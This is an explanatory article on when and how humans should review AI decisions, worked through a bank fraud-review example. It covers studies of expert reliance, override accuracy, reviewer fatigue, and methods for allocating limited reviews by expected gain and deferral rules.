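The fact-checkers resisted the AI and the analysts followed it, probably in large part because the fact-checkers saw only a number and could look up the answer, whereas the analysts heard an argument on questions that no search could settle. The two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. Skill does not reliably protect reviewers either. In a study of 50 professional mammogram readers described by The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers with computer assistance than without it.

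*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The researchers trained two AI models on slightly different historical data. The models were about equally accurate but placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, the admissions officer saw the score from one model, chosen at random. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, even when the two models disagreed widely.

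The uncertainty in this experiment was the disagreement between models, which the officers never saw. They saw one score from 1 to 10, with no interval or second opinion, so we can't tell from the result whether showing an interval would change their decisions. The score had so little influence, though, that the result does suggest an interval would have changed little. The score was meant only as a rough signal alongside essays and recommendation letters. The officers may have compensated for its faults or simply ignored it, and we can't tell which, because there is no correct admission decision to compare theirs with.

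Because reviewers' responses vary this much, the bank has to measure how its own analysts respond. It can show them the model's answer for a random half of the reviewed payments. Suppose after 20 days it knows the correct answer for 2,000 payments in each half, and the analysts erred on 6% of those without the model's answer and 4% of those with it. Showing the answer then reduces the error rate by 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 3.3 points.

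Alternatively, analysts can record one decision before they see the model's answer and a final one afterwards, which gives both measurements for every payment. However, they may put less work into the first decision if they know the answer is coming. Asking analysts whether the model influenced them can't replace either method, because few of Anthropic's participants mentioned the agent.

### Overrides

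Reviewing a payment changes the outcome only when the analyst overrides the model's decision, so the bank should count how many overrides correct an error and how many introduce one. If analysts override 20 of 200 decisions and 13 of those overrides are right, the Wilson interval for the share of correct overrides is 43% to 82%. That range includes 50%, so the bank can't yet tell whether overrides correct more errors than they cause.

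*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how bail judges in a large American city overrode an algorithm's recommendations to release or detain defendants. The judges were supposed to detain only people likely to miss court or be arrested again, which the study calls misconduct. The researchers compared each judge's misconduct rate with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, because a strict judge sees less misconduct just by releasing fewer people. A bank likewise needs to compare each analyst with its AI at the same rate of blocked payments, because an analyst who blocks more payments will miss less fraud.

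The algorithm would have released some people whom the judges detained, and because of selective labels, no one could observe how those people would have behaved. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient judges released many defendants similar to those whom strict judges detained. The researchers extrapolated from the differences between judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if everyone below a given risk score had been released. They repeated this for many cut-offs and corrected the results for sampling error in each judge's record. Several ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

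On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than random choice.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey about setting money bail, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

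So an average can hide valuable reviewers, and reviewers with extra information won't necessarily use it well. Assigning payments to analysts for review is a separate problem, but the bank can't begin to solve it without recording which analyst made each override.

### Accuracy that changes with workload

All these estimates assume that a reviewer's accuracy stays the same throughout the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* describes a system called FALCON, which instead models accuracy as depending on how many cases the reviewer has already handled in the session. Accuracy first rises as the reviewer warms up, then falls slowly, then quickly, and finally levels off. One of the paper's example curves, applied to a session of 100 cases, starts at 80%, peaks at 90% after 10 cases, and is still at 89% after 40. It drops to 75% after 60 and 61% after 80.

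Reviewing a case slightly changes how a person handles the next one. FALCON therefore uses both the case and the reviewer's workload so far to choose between the AI and the human. It learns by trial and error in simulated sessions, with a reward for each correct final decision. Training also sets a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases that go to the person. The penalty for deferring to the person rises when the policy defers too often and falls when it defers too rarely, until the share is back within the limits. A policy trained this way can save a fresh reviewer for hard cases and rely more on the AI late in a session.

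In tests on four collections of images, FALCON was consistently more accurate than earlier methods at the same automation rate. It also worked without retraining for reviewers with fatigue patterns it had not been trained on. But all the reviewers were simulated, and their fatigue followed the kind of curve FALCON was built to handle, so the tests favoured it. The simulated reviewers were also equally likely to err on easy and hard images, and they never recovered during a session, even after a long run of cases that went to the AI.

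Real reviewers' speed and accuracy may change as they review more cases. In the first stage of the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that participants became faster, and possibly more accurate, after about 25 statements. The bank's analysts each review 20 payments a day, and whether this tires them depends on how long each payment takes. The bank can find out by recording where each test payment falls in the shift and comparing early and late error rates. It should randomize the order of payments, because otherwise a run of hard cases in the afternoon would look like fatigue.

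### Reasons for review other than accuracy

If the measurements show that analysts are no better than the model on some type of payment, the argument for automating it is strong, because review costs money, delays customers and takes time that analysts could use better elsewhere. In the fact-checking experiment, requiring people to decide every statement, even with the AI's help, reduced accuracy from 74.9% to 72.3%.

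Private information can still justify review, but only if the tests missed it. If analysts took their tests without a phone, the bank should test them again with one before it automates anything. If they could already use everything they know and were still no better, the possibility that they have private information is a weak reason to keep paying for review.

Accountability is a separate issue, because customers may be entitled to an explanation from someone who can change the decision. Per-case review provides this only if the reviewer exercises independent judgment. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who work with an agent still make the decisions that matter, and the trial gives grounds to doubt it. An analyst who signs 200 decisions after merely accepting them takes the blame for errors without adding a check.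 For routine payments, it seems better to have a named manager answer for the automated rule and let customers appeal to someone with time to investigate than to have a reviewer rush through every case.

Human review can make decisions more or less fair. Lee and colleagues cite research in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reduced the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. They also cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. An organisation that keeps human review for fairness should therefore compare overrides across groups, as it would compare errors.

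When the law requires a person to decide, a person must review the case whether or not that improves accuracy, and these reviews still use up capacity. If customers had a right to a human decision whenever a block would close their account, and this happened 60 times a day, the bank would have 140 reviews left for everything else. It would also have to decide whether to show the analysts the model's answer in these cases. Doing so would probably reduce errors, as it did for the fact-checkers who had to judge every statement, but it could also turn the required human decision into a formality. Having analysts record a decision before they see the model's answer preserves some independence but takes a little more time.

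## Choosing which cases to review when the number is fixed

In the simplest case, the bank has 200 reviews for an overnight batch of 1,000 payments, and any analyst can take any payment. For a group of payments on which every error costs the same,

gain from review = cost of an error × (AI's error rate − error rate after review)

If the two kinds of error have different costs, the bank compares expected costs instead of error rates. It then reviews the payments in order from highest to lowest gain, stopping when it has used all 200 reviews or when the next payment has no positive gain.

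Reviewing the payments with the largest gains minimizes the expected cost. If the bank reviewed a payment with a gain of $2 and left out one with a gain of $5, swapping them would lower the expected cost by $3. In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) proved more generally that, for any fixed model and any cap on the share of cases that people review, the best policy sends a case to a person when the model's expected loss exceeds the person's by more than a certain cutoff.

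The bank has to average the reviewers' losses, which is different from calculating the loss from their average answer. Suppose two analysts estimate the damage from a disputed payment at $100 and $300, and the true figure is $200. Their average estimate is exactly right, but whichever analyst handles the payment will be $100 off.

### An example with four groups

In this example, the 1,000 payments fall into four groups. An error costs five units in group D, which contains unusually large payments, and one unit in the other groups. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

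| Group | Payments | AI's error rate | Analysts' error rate | Cost per error | Gain per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 2% (1–3%) | 4% (3–5%) | 1 | −0.02 |
| B | 200 | 15% (12–18%) | 5% (3–7%) | 1 | 0.10 |
| C | 150 | 20% (8–40%) | 18% (14–22%) | 1 | 0.02 |
| D | 50 | 12% (10–14%) | 3% (2–4%) | 5 | 0.45 |

If the AI decides everything, its errors cost an average of 102 units a day, with 12 from group A and 30 from each of the other groups. The way the bank ranks the payments determines how much of this the 200 reviews save.

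| Ranking by | Payments reviewed | Units saved |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gain | 50 from D, 150 from B | 37.5 |
| Lower bound of the gain | 50 from D, 150 from B | 37.5 |
| Upper bound of the gain | 50 from D, 150 from C | 25.5 |
| Width of the AI's interval | 150 from C, 50 from B | 8 |

Group D ranks first by estimated gain because errors there cause large losses and analysts make few of them. The 50 reviews in D save 22.5 units, and the 150 in B save 15. The AI has its highest error rate in group C, but the analysts are nearly as bad there, so review achieves little.

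For the lower bound, the bank subtracts the analysts' highest plausible error rate from the AI's lowest plausible rate. This gives 0.30 for D, 0.05 for B, −0.04 for A and −0.14 for C. Group C drops from third place to last, but this doesn't change which cases are reviewed because the reviews run out before third place.

The upper bound uses the AI's highest plausible error rate and the analysts' lowest. This gives C a gain of 0.26 and B a gain of 0.15, because the AI could be wrong on as many as 40% of the payments in C. The bank therefore uses 150 reviews on C, where they save 3 units, instead of on B, where they would save 15.

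The AI's interval is 32 percentage points wide in C, 6 in B, 4 in D and 2 in A. Ranking by width leaves out D altogether and saves 8 units, hardly more than the 6.7 the bank would save on average by choosing 200 payments at random. The width shows how uncertain the bank is about the AI's error rate, but it contains no information about the analysts or the cost of an error.

These savings assume that the estimated error rates are correct. If the AI is actually wrong on 40% of the payments in C, reviewing all of them would save 33 units, and the upper bound would have given the best of the four rankings.

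Subtracting opposite ends of two intervals also overstates the uncertainty, because both estimates are unlikely to be that far off in unfavourable directions at once. If the two estimates are independent, a better lower bound is the estimated gain minus √(x² + y²), where x and y are the distances from each estimate to the relevant end of its interval. For group B, this is 0.10 − √(0.03² + 0.02²), or about 0.064 instead of 0.05. The order of the groups stays the same here.

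### What one more review is worth

The last payment that the bank reviews comes from group B and has a gain of 0.10, which is the cutoff. Reviewing another payment would displace one from B, so the bank would give up a gain of 0.10 units. A payment from C has a gain of only 0.02, so reviewing it instead would leave the bank 0.08 units worse off.

The cutoff depends on how many payments the bank can review each day. With fewer than 50 reviews, it is 0.45, because another group D payment is always waiting. It is 0.10 between 50 and 250 reviews and 0.02 between 250 and 400. Beyond 400 it is zero, and the bank should leave the extra reviews unused, because the only payments left are in group A, where analysts do worse than the AI.

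The bank can use this to work out what more staff would be worth. An extra analyst who reviews 20 payments a day would save 2 units a day now, but only 0.4 if the bank could already review 250. If the bank pays for each review separately, it should subtract that price from every gain before it ranks the payments.

Okati and colleagues give a formula for the cutoff. If b is the share of cases that people can review, the cutoff is the value of t, zero or more, that minimises

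t × b + average of max(gain − t, 0)

We can read t as the minimum saving that justifies reviewing a payment. If t is below 0.10, at least 250 payments qualify, which is too many. If t is above 0.10, only the 50 payments in D do. The expression reaches its minimum at t = 0.10 when b = 0.2. Its value there is 0.0375 units per payment, or 37.5 per thousand payments, which is exactly what the best allocation saves.

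The 200 payments in B are tied at the cutoff and only 150 places remain, so the bank can pick among them at random. With finer estimates there would be few ties. The bank would then need to predict the gain for each new payment, since it can't observe the true label or the analyst's answer in advance. Okati and colleagues train a separate model to predict which cases belong above the cutoff.

An organisation can also start by setting a cost per review instead of a fixed number of reviews. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) distinguishes models that require an explicit cost for declining to answer from models that only limit how often the system may decline. A bank usually knows how many analysts it employs better than it knows what a review is worth, so a limit is the more natural starting point. The cutoff chosen to meet that limit then implies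 a cost per review.

### Reviewing the cases nearest the decision boundary

Many systems set two thresholds on the model's probability and send every case between them to a person. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study this rule with a fixed review budget, assuming that the model is calibrated and reviewers are never wrong. When the aim is to get as many decisions right as possible, both kinds of error count equally, and the rule gives the same result as ranking by gain.

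Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent. The model is wrong with probability p if it approves the payment and 1 − p if it blocks it. It chooses the likelier answer, so the probability that a perfect review corrects an error is the smaller of p and 1 − p. This probability is highest at p = 0.5 and falls equally fast on both sides. The bank should therefore review the payments with p closest to 0.5, which puts the two thresholds at equal distances from 0.5. The distance between them depends on how many payments the bank can review and how many have p close to 0.5.

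The symmetry disappears when errors have different costs. Suppose an approved fraud costs the bank $90 and a blocked genuine payment costs it $10. A perfect review saves the whole expected cost of the AI's decision. This saving peaks at the 10% decision boundary and falls much faster below it than above it. If the cutoff is a saving of $4.50, the bank should review payments with fraud probabilities between 5% and 55%. The bank has to measure closeness to the boundary in dollars, because a payment at 50% is a better use of a review than one at 4%, although it is much further from the boundary in percentage points.

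Analysts' errors do not change the ranking if they cost the same on average for every payment. The bank then subtracts the same amount from each gain, which changes only the stopping point. The ranking changes if analysts find some payments harder than others. Suppose both kinds of error cost one unit, and analysts are wrong 40% of the time on payments at p = 0.5 but 5% of the time at p = 0.3. The gains are then 0.10 and 0.25, so the bank should prefer the payment further from the boundary. The two-threshold rule is therefore safer when analysts have information that the model lacks.

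Muric and Minton also simulated batches of 10,000 cases in which most scores were close to 0 or 1. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of true positives that the system finds. Reviewing 20% of the cases gave an F1 of about 0.93 at best, and further reviews added less and less. They also used scores from a real system that matches records belonging to the same entity, where reviewing fewer than 3% of the pairs gave an F1 above 0.985. They had no true labels for those pairs, so they computed this F1 from the model's own scores. It therefore shows what review could achieve if the model were calibrated and the reviewers made no mistakes.

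If F1 is the goal, the best single cutoff is half the highest F1 the model can reach, so a model with a best F1 of 0.8 should use a cutoff of 0.4. The most useful cases to review are then no longer centred on 0.5. A bank that can put a cost on each kind of error doesn't need F1 and can rank cases directly by gain.

### Deferring when an interval crosses the boundary

The rules so far use only the estimate. Another approach is to defer a case when the interval around the estimate contains the decision boundary, because the data are then consistent with either action being better. Much of the research on this idea concerns medical treatment, where the estimate is a treatment effect (the difference between a patient's expected outcomes with and without the treatment) and the boundary is zero.

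Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (*Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, 2020) withheld recommendations for the patients whose estimated effects were most uncertain. They ran each neural network many times with different parts switched off at random, and used the variance of the resulting estimates to measure uncertainty. In one test, which used real data on infants with simulated outcomes, they left children of unmarried mothers out of the training data but included them in the test data. For one model, the typical error in the estimated effect was 1.3 when they withheld the most uncertain half of its recommendations, compared with 2.3 when they withheld half at random. The usual practice of excluding patients who almost always or almost never received the treatment was no better than withholding at random for this model.

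A decision can be clear even when the variance is large. A patient whose benefit is between 5 and 15 should receive the treatment, but the choice is unclear for a patient whose effect is between −1 and 1, despite the narrower range, because the treatment could help or harm. Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding*, therefore withheld a recommendation when the interval included zero.

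Their interval also allows for hidden factors that affected both who was treated and how patients fared. Γ measures how strong these factors could be. At Γ = 1 there are none, and at Γ = 2 they could have doubled or halved a patient's odds of treatment. A larger Γ gives a wider interval. For each patient, the researchers find the smallest Γ at which the interval reaches zero, and they defer the patients with the smallest values first. This ranks the patients, so the method works with a fixed number of reviews. In a test with one hidden factor, the remaining recommendations were more accurate when the interval included every source of uncertainty than when it included only hidden factors or only the lack of similar patients.

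Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, build the same idea into a framework for hospitals and apply it to heart failure patients who develop kidney injury. They suggest deferring when the range of plausible effects includes both benefit and harm. They also note that including more patients does not reduce the uncertainty due to hidden factors, though starting to measure those factors may.

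For classification, the equivalent is to accept the model's answer when its prediction set contains a single label and otherwise send the case to a reviewer, as *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) does. Like a fixed confidence cutoff, this rule doesn't account for how many cases reviewers can handle.

Both papers by Jesson and colleagues measured errors only among the recommendations the system kept. The 2020 paper explicitly applied no penalty for deferring a case. The results show that these rules find cases where the model is unreliable, but give no evidence that a doctor would do better on them.

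Whether boundary crossing is a good rule for the bank depends on what its analysts can find out. Suppose a payment to an established merchant has an estimated fraud probability of 12%, with an interval of 11% to 13%, and a payment to a new merchant has an estimate of 4%, with an interval of 1% to 15%. Only the new merchant's interval contains the 10% boundary, so the rule sends that payment to an analyst. But if the analyst can phone the cardholder and learn for certain whether a payment is genuine, reviewing the payment to the established merchant is worth $8.80, while reviewing the payment to the new one is worth only $3.60.

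Now suppose the analyst can't reach the cardholder but knows the merchants' true fraud rates. Reviewing the payment to the established merchant is worthless, because the bank should block it for any fraud rate between 11% and 13%. For the new merchant, suppose the true rate is either 1% or 15%. An average of 4% then implies a 21% chance that it is 15%, in which case blocking the payment instead of approving it would save $5. The review is therefore worth about $1.07. The crossing rule picks the right payment here because the analyst supplies the knowledge that more data would have, but it picks the wrong one when the analyst can find out whether the particular payment is fraudulent.

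The bank should also be careful about which interval it uses. In the four-group example, the interval for the gain from review runs from −0.14 to 0.26 in group C but lies entirely above zero in groups B and D. If the bank reviewed payments because this interval crossed zero, it would choose group C, save 3 units, and leave out the payments on which review clearly helps.

### Intervals around the choice of decision-maker

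An interval for the gain can still show whether the bank knows who should decide. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) applies this idea to the rejector, the component of a learning-to-defer system that predicts who is more likely to be right and routes the case to them. A badly fitted rejector can spoil the whole system, even if the model and the experts are good. Fang and Nalisnick use conformal prediction so that the rejector can give a set or an interval instead of a yes or no to deferral. They report safer decisions on tasks ranging from images to hate speech. In an earlier version, they tested these sets on a standard collection of small photographs, using them for abstention and for a form of consensus prediction.

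For the four groups, such a set would contain only the AI for A, only the analysts for B and D, and both for C. B and D contain 250 payments and the bank has only 200 reviews, so it still has to rank B and D by gain. There is also little room for consensus. Requiring the AI and an analyst to agree on every payment in C would use 150 reviews on the group where reviews save least, while leaving C to the AI would use none.

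Ranking by the lower bound of the gain is a milder way to account for the same uncertainty. In the example, it gave the same allocation as ranking by the estimated gain because the poorly measured group also had a small gain. If the AI's estimated error rate in C were instead 35%, with an interval of 8% to 60%, the estimated gain would be 0.17, higher than in B, but the lower bound would still be −0.14. Ranking by estimated gain would then save an expected 48 units, compared with 37.5 for ranking by the lower bound.

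### When the mean is enough

A bank that wants to minimise its expected cost could argue that it doesn't need these intervals. Suppose the AI's error rate in group C is equally likely to be 8% or 32%. Reviewing all 150 payments then either loses 15 units or saves 21. The average saving is 3 units, the same as if the error rate were known to be 20%. This is because the cost is proportional to the error rate, so the expected cost depends only on the average error rate. Okati and colleagues' rule also uses only expected losses.

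The objection is right about a single batch of payments if the means are good, but to get good means the bank needs to know how precise its estimates are. Suppose it divides its payments into 20 small groups, each with a true gain of 0.05 and an estimate that has a standard error of 0.05. The group that looks best will have an estimated gain of about 0.14 on average, purely by luck, and will outrank group B with its well-measured 0.10. The bank can correct for this with partial pooling, as with the analysts' test results, and then rank by the mean alone.

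The bank also needs intervals if it has to guarantee a result. Its regulator might want evidence that review reduces errors on every type of payment the bank sends to analysts, and an estimated gain of 0.02 doesn't provide that evidence when its interval starts at −0.14. If every true error rate in the example lies within its interval, reviewing D and B saves at least 22.5 units, while reviewing D and C could lose 6.

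The objection also assumes that today's reviews have no effect on tomorrow's decisions. If the AI's error rate in C is really 32%, moving 150 reviews there from B would save another 6 units every day. A few exploratory reviews in C may therefore be worthwhile even though their immediate gain is small.

Finally, a bank may accept higher average losses to limit the damage from a bad outcome it can't rule out. The lower bound of the gain isn't necessarily the cautious choice for such a bank, because it protects against wasting reviews but not against an AI that is much worse than it looks. Suppose every error rate is at the top of its interval. If the bank has reviewed D and most of B, its errors cost 107.5 units, of which 60 come from the unreviewed payments in C. If it has reviewed D and C, they cost 97. So a bank that mainly fears a very bad day should review C instead of B, although this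 costs it 12 more units on an average day.

Caution also depends on the default action. Jesson and colleagues tested a policy that recommends treatment only if the whole interval favours it and otherwise defaults to no treatment. In their simulations, underestimating hidden influence raised the error more than overestimating it. When the true Γ was about 4.5, a policy built for 1.6 had an error score of 3.99, compared with 0.13 for one built for the right value. When the true Γ was about 1.6, a policy built for 4.5 scored 0.38, compared with 0.07. The bank can use the same approach, but it must first choose whether the AI or an analyst decides when the evidence is unclear. With only 200 reviews for 1,000 payments, the default will usually have to be the AI.

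### Ranking by whether review would change the decision

An analyst's review can improve the model's prediction but has no value if the bank would make the same decision anyway. Suppose the model estimates a 4% probability of fraud, and the analyst's findings will move it to either 2% or 8%. The bank approves the payment in both cases. Now take a payment at 8%, where the findings will move the probability to either 3% or 20%. Because the two outcomes must average 8%, the chance that the probability rises to 20% is about 29%. If it does, the bank would block the payment, at an expected cost of $8 instead of $18 for approving it. The review therefore has about a 29% chance of saving $10, which makes it worth about $2.94.

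In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) base a ranking on this distinction. They define "boundary regret" as the loss from keeping the model's action after learning what the reviewer thinks, and give a computer-checked proof that its expected value equals the value of consulting the reviewer. That value assumes the organisation makes the best possible use of the reviewer's opinion, so it is an upper limit on the gain from review in practice.

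The ranking was tested on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had checked for five conditions, giving 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. For each radiologist, the majority view of the other four served as the correct answer. Before receiving the radiologist's opinion on an image, the system predicted what that opinion might be, how it would change the probability of disease, and how much it would improve the resulting decision. The system then ranked the images by that expected improvement.

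Shah and colleagues compared this with several simpler rankings. Margin ranks images by how close the model's probability is to the decision boundary. Entropy ranks them by how close the probability is to 50%, regardless of which error is more serious. The table gives the points gained per 100 images, compared with no review. A correct answer earns one point, or five for correctly identifying disease when missed disease is the more serious error.

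| Costs | Share reviewed | Decision value | Margin | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Equal | 10% | 8.8 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Equal | 20% | 16.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 7.6 |
| Equal | 50% | 33.3 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 20.2 |
| Missed disease five times worse | 5% | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Missed disease five times worse | 10% | 10.0 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Missed disease five times worse | 20% | 19.1 | 18.9 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
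| Missed disease five times worse | 50% | 41.1 | 41.6 | 29.6 | 26.6 |

When both kinds of error are equally bad, the decision boundary is at 50%, so margin and entropy produce the same ranking. Decision value does better because it also accounts for which images the radiologist is likely to judge differently from the AI. When missing disease is five times as bad as a false alarm, the boundary moves to about 17%. Entropy still selects images near 50% and performs much worse, while margin performs about as well as decision value.

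In a third setting, a false alarm counted as five times worse than a miss, which put the decision boundary at a probability of five sixths. Few images had probabilities near that boundary, and for 18 of the 25 combinations the radiologist's opinion could not change any decision. No method gained more than about 0.3 points at any budget, even though the radiologists were just as skilled as before. Among the tenth of images on which the radiologists disagreed most with the model, an average of 97% had no estimated decision value.

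With equal costs and a 20% budget, ranking cases by how much the radiologist would improve the model's predictions gained only 9.2 points, slightly more than random selection. The bank should therefore not send payments to analysts merely because analysts know more about them.

Weighting the errors wrongly was nearly as harmful. When Shah and colleagues ranked the images as if both errors were equally serious, although missing disease was five times worse, the 20% they selected included none of the images in the correct selection. The gain fell from about 19 points to about 12.5, close to what random selection achieved. A bank should work out what its errors cost before it puts much effort into refining its probabilities.

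The gains in this experiment are probably larger than most organisations would see. Reviewing half the images with equal costs raised accuracy by 33 percentage points, so the model alone must have been wrong on at least 33% of the images. Part of the gain may also have come from recalibration. The researchers adjusted the model's probabilities with a single scaling factor, which can't move a probability from one side of 50% to the other. They calculated the probabilities after review with a regression, which can. This affects all the rankings, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the size of the gains.

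Decision value's lead over margin was also less consistent in tests with six versions of the model and eight radiologists. When 5% of cases were reviewed and both kinds of error counted equally, decision value gained 4.1 points and margin gained 4.0. When 20% were reviewed and missed disease counted as five times worse, they gained 15.6 and 12.5. Margin needs only calibrated probabilities and the costs of errors, so it is a sensible starting point for the bank. Decision value is worth trying once the bank has enough reviewed payments to predict how analysts will respond.

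Both depend on calibrated probabilities, which prediction sets with the right coverage do not ensure. In a simulation, Shah and colleagues shifted the model's probabilities enough to turn 10% into 23%. The system then assigned a positive value to review in about half of the cases where it was worthless.

### Choosing what to check within a case

The bank can also have analysts review more cases by asking them to check only part of each one. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) study this choice for scientific peer review. They divide the assessment of a paper into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence. A language model rates all ten, and a person assesses only a few. They aim to predict the average score the paper's reviewers gave it.

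Under a linear model, the value of having a person assess one aspect is

(relevance to the final score)² × (variance in human judgments that the AI's ratings do not explain)

Having a person rate an aspect adds little if the aspect hardly affects the score, or if the AI's ratings already predict the person's. The size of their disagreement doesn't matter. If the AI always rates clarity two points too high, the system can subtract two points without asking anyone. But only a person can supply the missing information about originality when the AI gives almost every paper the same rating and people's ratings vary widely.

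Tan and colleagues tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, with ratings from three inexpensive language models. Predictions from the AI's ratings plus human assessments of three aspects were about as accurate as predictions from human assessments of all ten aspects without AI. With GPT-5-mini, for example, the average errors were 0.475 and 0.481 points, respectively. The AI's ratings alone gave an error of about 0.70. Choosing aspects by relevance alone was often worse than choosing at random. Choosing the aspects where the AI and human were predicted to disagree most also did much worse than using the formula.

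The formula chose the same three aspects for every paper: the strength of the evidence, originality and significance. A fixed list of those three performed just as well, so this dataset gave no reason to adapt the choice to each paper. The results are also probably optimistic, because the researchers had no separate human ratings of the ten aspects and used a language model to extract them from the same written reviews whose scores they were trying to predict. When they took the ratings from one reviewer and predicted the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still achieved about 89% to 94% of the improvement from adding all ten human ratings to the AI's.

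The bank could use the same formula to choose between phoning the cardholder, checking the device and investigating the merchant. It would have to measure how much time this saves, since an analyst may need several minutes to read the file whichever check comes next. Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved, for a similar reason. The formula is also unsuited to rare but serious problems. It never selected a paper's ethics for human assessment, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed ethics and so the human ratings hardly varied. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always assess such aspects. In their data, this added one human assessment per paper and barely changed the accuracy of the predictions.

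## Assigning cases to a team with individual limits

When ten analysts with different strengths can each review at most 20 payments, the bank has to choose which 200 payments to review and who reviews each one.

Let c(i, j) be the expected cost in dollars if decision-maker j decides payment i, where j is the AI or one of the analysts:

c(i, j) = 90 × P(j approves i and i is fraudulent) + 10 × P(j blocks i and i is genuine)

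Let x(i, j) be 1 if payment i goes to j and 0 if it does not. The bank chooses these values to minimise the sum of c(i, j) × x(i, j) over all payments and decision-makers, subject to two conditions:

- Every payment has exactly one decision-maker.
- Analyst j receives at most H(j) payments from the batch, here 20.

The AI can decide any number of payments. Minimising the total cost still means maximising the total gain from review, but each payment now has ten possible gains, one for each analyst. The limit does not account for fatigue, which may make an analyst's twentieth review worse than the first.

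### Why assigning cases in turn fails

Suppose two reviewers have time for one case each, and their error rates are as follows.

| | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 5% | 10% |
| Reviewer 2 | 8% | 40% |

If the easy case comes up first and goes to the best available person, reviewer 1 takes it. Reviewer 2 is left with the hard case, and the expected number of errors is 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. Swapping the cases lowers this to 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18. Reviewer 1 has a lower error rate on both cases, by 3 percentage points on the easy one and 30 on the hard one.

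Assigning the hard case first would have worked here, but it doesn't always. Suppose the two reviewers' error rates were 40% and 42% on the hard case, and 5% and 25% on the easy one. Assigning the hard case first would then give 0.65 expected errors, while the best assignment gives 0.47. The best assignment depends on how much worse the alternative reviewer is for each case. That in turn depends on who still has time, so the system has to consider the whole batch together.

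Wu and colleagues prove that the best assignment can be described by a penalty on using each decision-maker's time. Each case goes to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting their penalty. In the first example, any penalty between 0.03 and 0.30 for reviewer 1 and none for reviewer 2 produces the right assignment. A second slot for reviewer 1 would reduce expected errors from 0.18 to 0.15, while a second slot for reviewer 2 would not change them. A bank can use these penalties to decide whose overtime is worth paying for.

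The bank also needs to know whether the estimated error rates are precise enough to justify the swap. If each of the four rates came from 50 test cases, the reduction of 0.27 errors would have a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.46. With a quarter as many test cases, the interval would be twice as wide and would include zero.

### DeCCaF: predicting who will be right

Alves and colleagues built an early system of this kind, called DeCCaF, at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. It works in four steps:

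1. Train a classifier on past cases to estimate the probability of fraud.
2. Train a single "expertise model" for the whole team. Its inputs are the details of a case and the identity of the analyst, and its output is the probability that this analyst decides the case correctly.
3. Write the limits in a capacity matrix, with a row for each batch and a column for each analyst. An analyst who is on holiday has a zero in that row.
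4. For each case in a batch, calculate the probability that the AI and each analyst would be right. A solver then finds the assignment with the highest total probability of correct decisions within the limits.

The expertise model needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is usually all an organisation has. Most earlier methods for teams required every analyst's decision on every training case. Because the team shares one model, it can also use colleagues' decisions to make predictions about an analyst with a short record, which is similar to partial pooling. The method uses the capacity matrix only in the third step, so the bank can change the rota without retraining anything.

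Alves and colleagues used a general-purpose solver and found that running it for more than 60 seconds did not significantly improve the results. They warn that such problems can take exponentially longer to solve as they grow. But with only the two conditions above, the bank has a transportation problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly and quickly. A general-purpose solver becomes useful if the bank adds more complicated conditions, such as requiring two analysts from different offices for certain payments.

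DeCCaF handles unequal costs by giving expensive errors more weight in training. This identifies the right decision-maker for a single case, but the solver then adds up the weighted probabilities of a correct decision as if every case had the same amount at stake. With the bank's costs, the average stake is $50 for a payment with a 50% chance of fraud and $11.60 for one with a 2% chance. Raising the weighted probability by 10 points is worth $5 on the riskier payment and $1.16 on the safer one, but DeCCaF counts both gains equally. The bank should give the solver expected costs in dollars instead, which requires predicting each analyst's two kinds of error separately.

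In the tests, nine simulated analysts and a classifier shared the alerts that another model had raised on applications for bank accounts, with roughly a tenth going to each. The applications were synthetic but based on real ones. The expertise model learned from about 2,900 decisions per analyst. In the main cost setting, with the lower of two alert rates, the costs per 100 alerts were:

| Who decides | Cost |
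|---|---|
| The classifier alone | 4.58 |
| Random assignment to the team | 4.00 |
| The best available decision-maker, case by case | 3.63 |
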